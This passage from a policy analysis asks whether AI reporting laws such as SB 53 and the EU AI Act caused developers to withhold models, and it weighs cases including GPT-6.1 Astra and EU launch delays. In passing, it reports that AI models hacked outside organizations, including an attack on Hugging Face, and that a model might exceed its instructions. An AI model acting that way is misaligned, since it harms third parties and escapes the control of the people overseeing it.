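The grounds for the order are disputed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed Amazon's analysis of Fable and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. It is much clearer that the order caused the withdrawal, which followed within days. Anthropic attributed the withdrawal to the order, and other developers' models stayed online. A legal requirement can therefore leave clear evidence of its effect, though an order to block users is much harder to ignore than a duty to write a report.

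Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model at President Trump's request. The company said the model did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, so the company's standards alone would not have required the limit. But it also said it was releasing the model in phases because of uncertainty about what people could do by combining the model with other tools.

### Products held back from the EU

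Companies have also launched AI products late in the EU or not launched them there at all. The best-known cases began between 2023 and 2025, and the companies mostly cited privacy or competition law.

Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not received an assessment of the privacy risks. Bard launched there a month later. Of the EU cases, this one comes closest to a reporting duty delaying a product, because European privacy law requires companies to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance. But the duty concerned personal data, not dangerous capabilities.

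In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The law requires Apple to make its products work with those of competitors, which Apple argued could weaken users' security. The features reached European iPhones the following spring.

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its new multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Axios reported that Meta's problem was with training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not with the AI Act. Meta still planned to release the models in the UK, which has nearly the same privacy law, so it probably objected to how EU regulators applied the law as well as to the law itself.

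OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora, in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU until the following February. The December launch also excluded the UK and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply, so the Act cannot explain the whole delay.

None of these four companies gave the AI Act's reporting duties as its reason, and the duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all four decisions. Companies can withdraw before a duty begins, as mineral buyers did in Central Africa. Meta's complaint about unpredictable regulation could have included the AI Act, but it was so vague that it is weak evidence that reporting duties were the cause.

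### No case passes the test of cause

| Case | Did it follow the duty? | Did developers outside the duty act differently? | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber restrictions | Yes, by five weeks | No comparable developer to judge by | Its own risk framework |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | No comparable developer to judge by | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic's release pause | Yes | No comparable developer to judge by | Inadequate misuse classifiers |
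| Evo 2's missing viruses | No | The Arc Institute was itself outside the duty | Risk of misuse |
| EU launches | No | OpenAI also left out countries without the duty | Mostly privacy or competition law |

The middle column is the hardest to fill in, because SB 53 covers nearly every American company able to build a comparable model. Developers' earlier behavior can serve as a substitute. In 2019, when no law required a report, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for nine months because it feared misuse. Anthropic added special safeguards against help with biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, before California passed SB 53. Evo 2 took only about 2% of the computing power that would have brought it under the law. Developers withhold and restrict models even without a reporting duty, so when they do so after one takes effect, the duty may not be the cause.

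The dates also fit other causes. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September 2026 that their models had hacked outside organizations. The European AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models during that period, on 2 August, so the dates alone don't show which of the two led developers to withhold models. But OpenAI's reporting duties were the same when it released GPT-6 Astra in early September and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of the month, while the test results were different.

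Fear of liability is also a plausible cause. By late September, Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. Releasing another model that OpenAI knew might exceed its instructions would have given prosecutors and injured companies a stronger case. That concern would apply even if OpenAI had no duty to report.

SB 53 could still have had an indirect effect, because it made OpenAI's promise of extra safeguards for high-risk models legally binding. The law may have discouraged OpenAI from relaxing its framework, in which case OpenAI could still truthfully name the framework as its reason for restricting GPT-5.3-Codex. But the maximum fine for one violation is small for OpenAI, and when it released the same model, it interpreted another promise in the framework narrowly enough to avoid a second set of safeguards. Internal messages about either decision would be better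 evidence of the law's influence than anything OpenAI has published.
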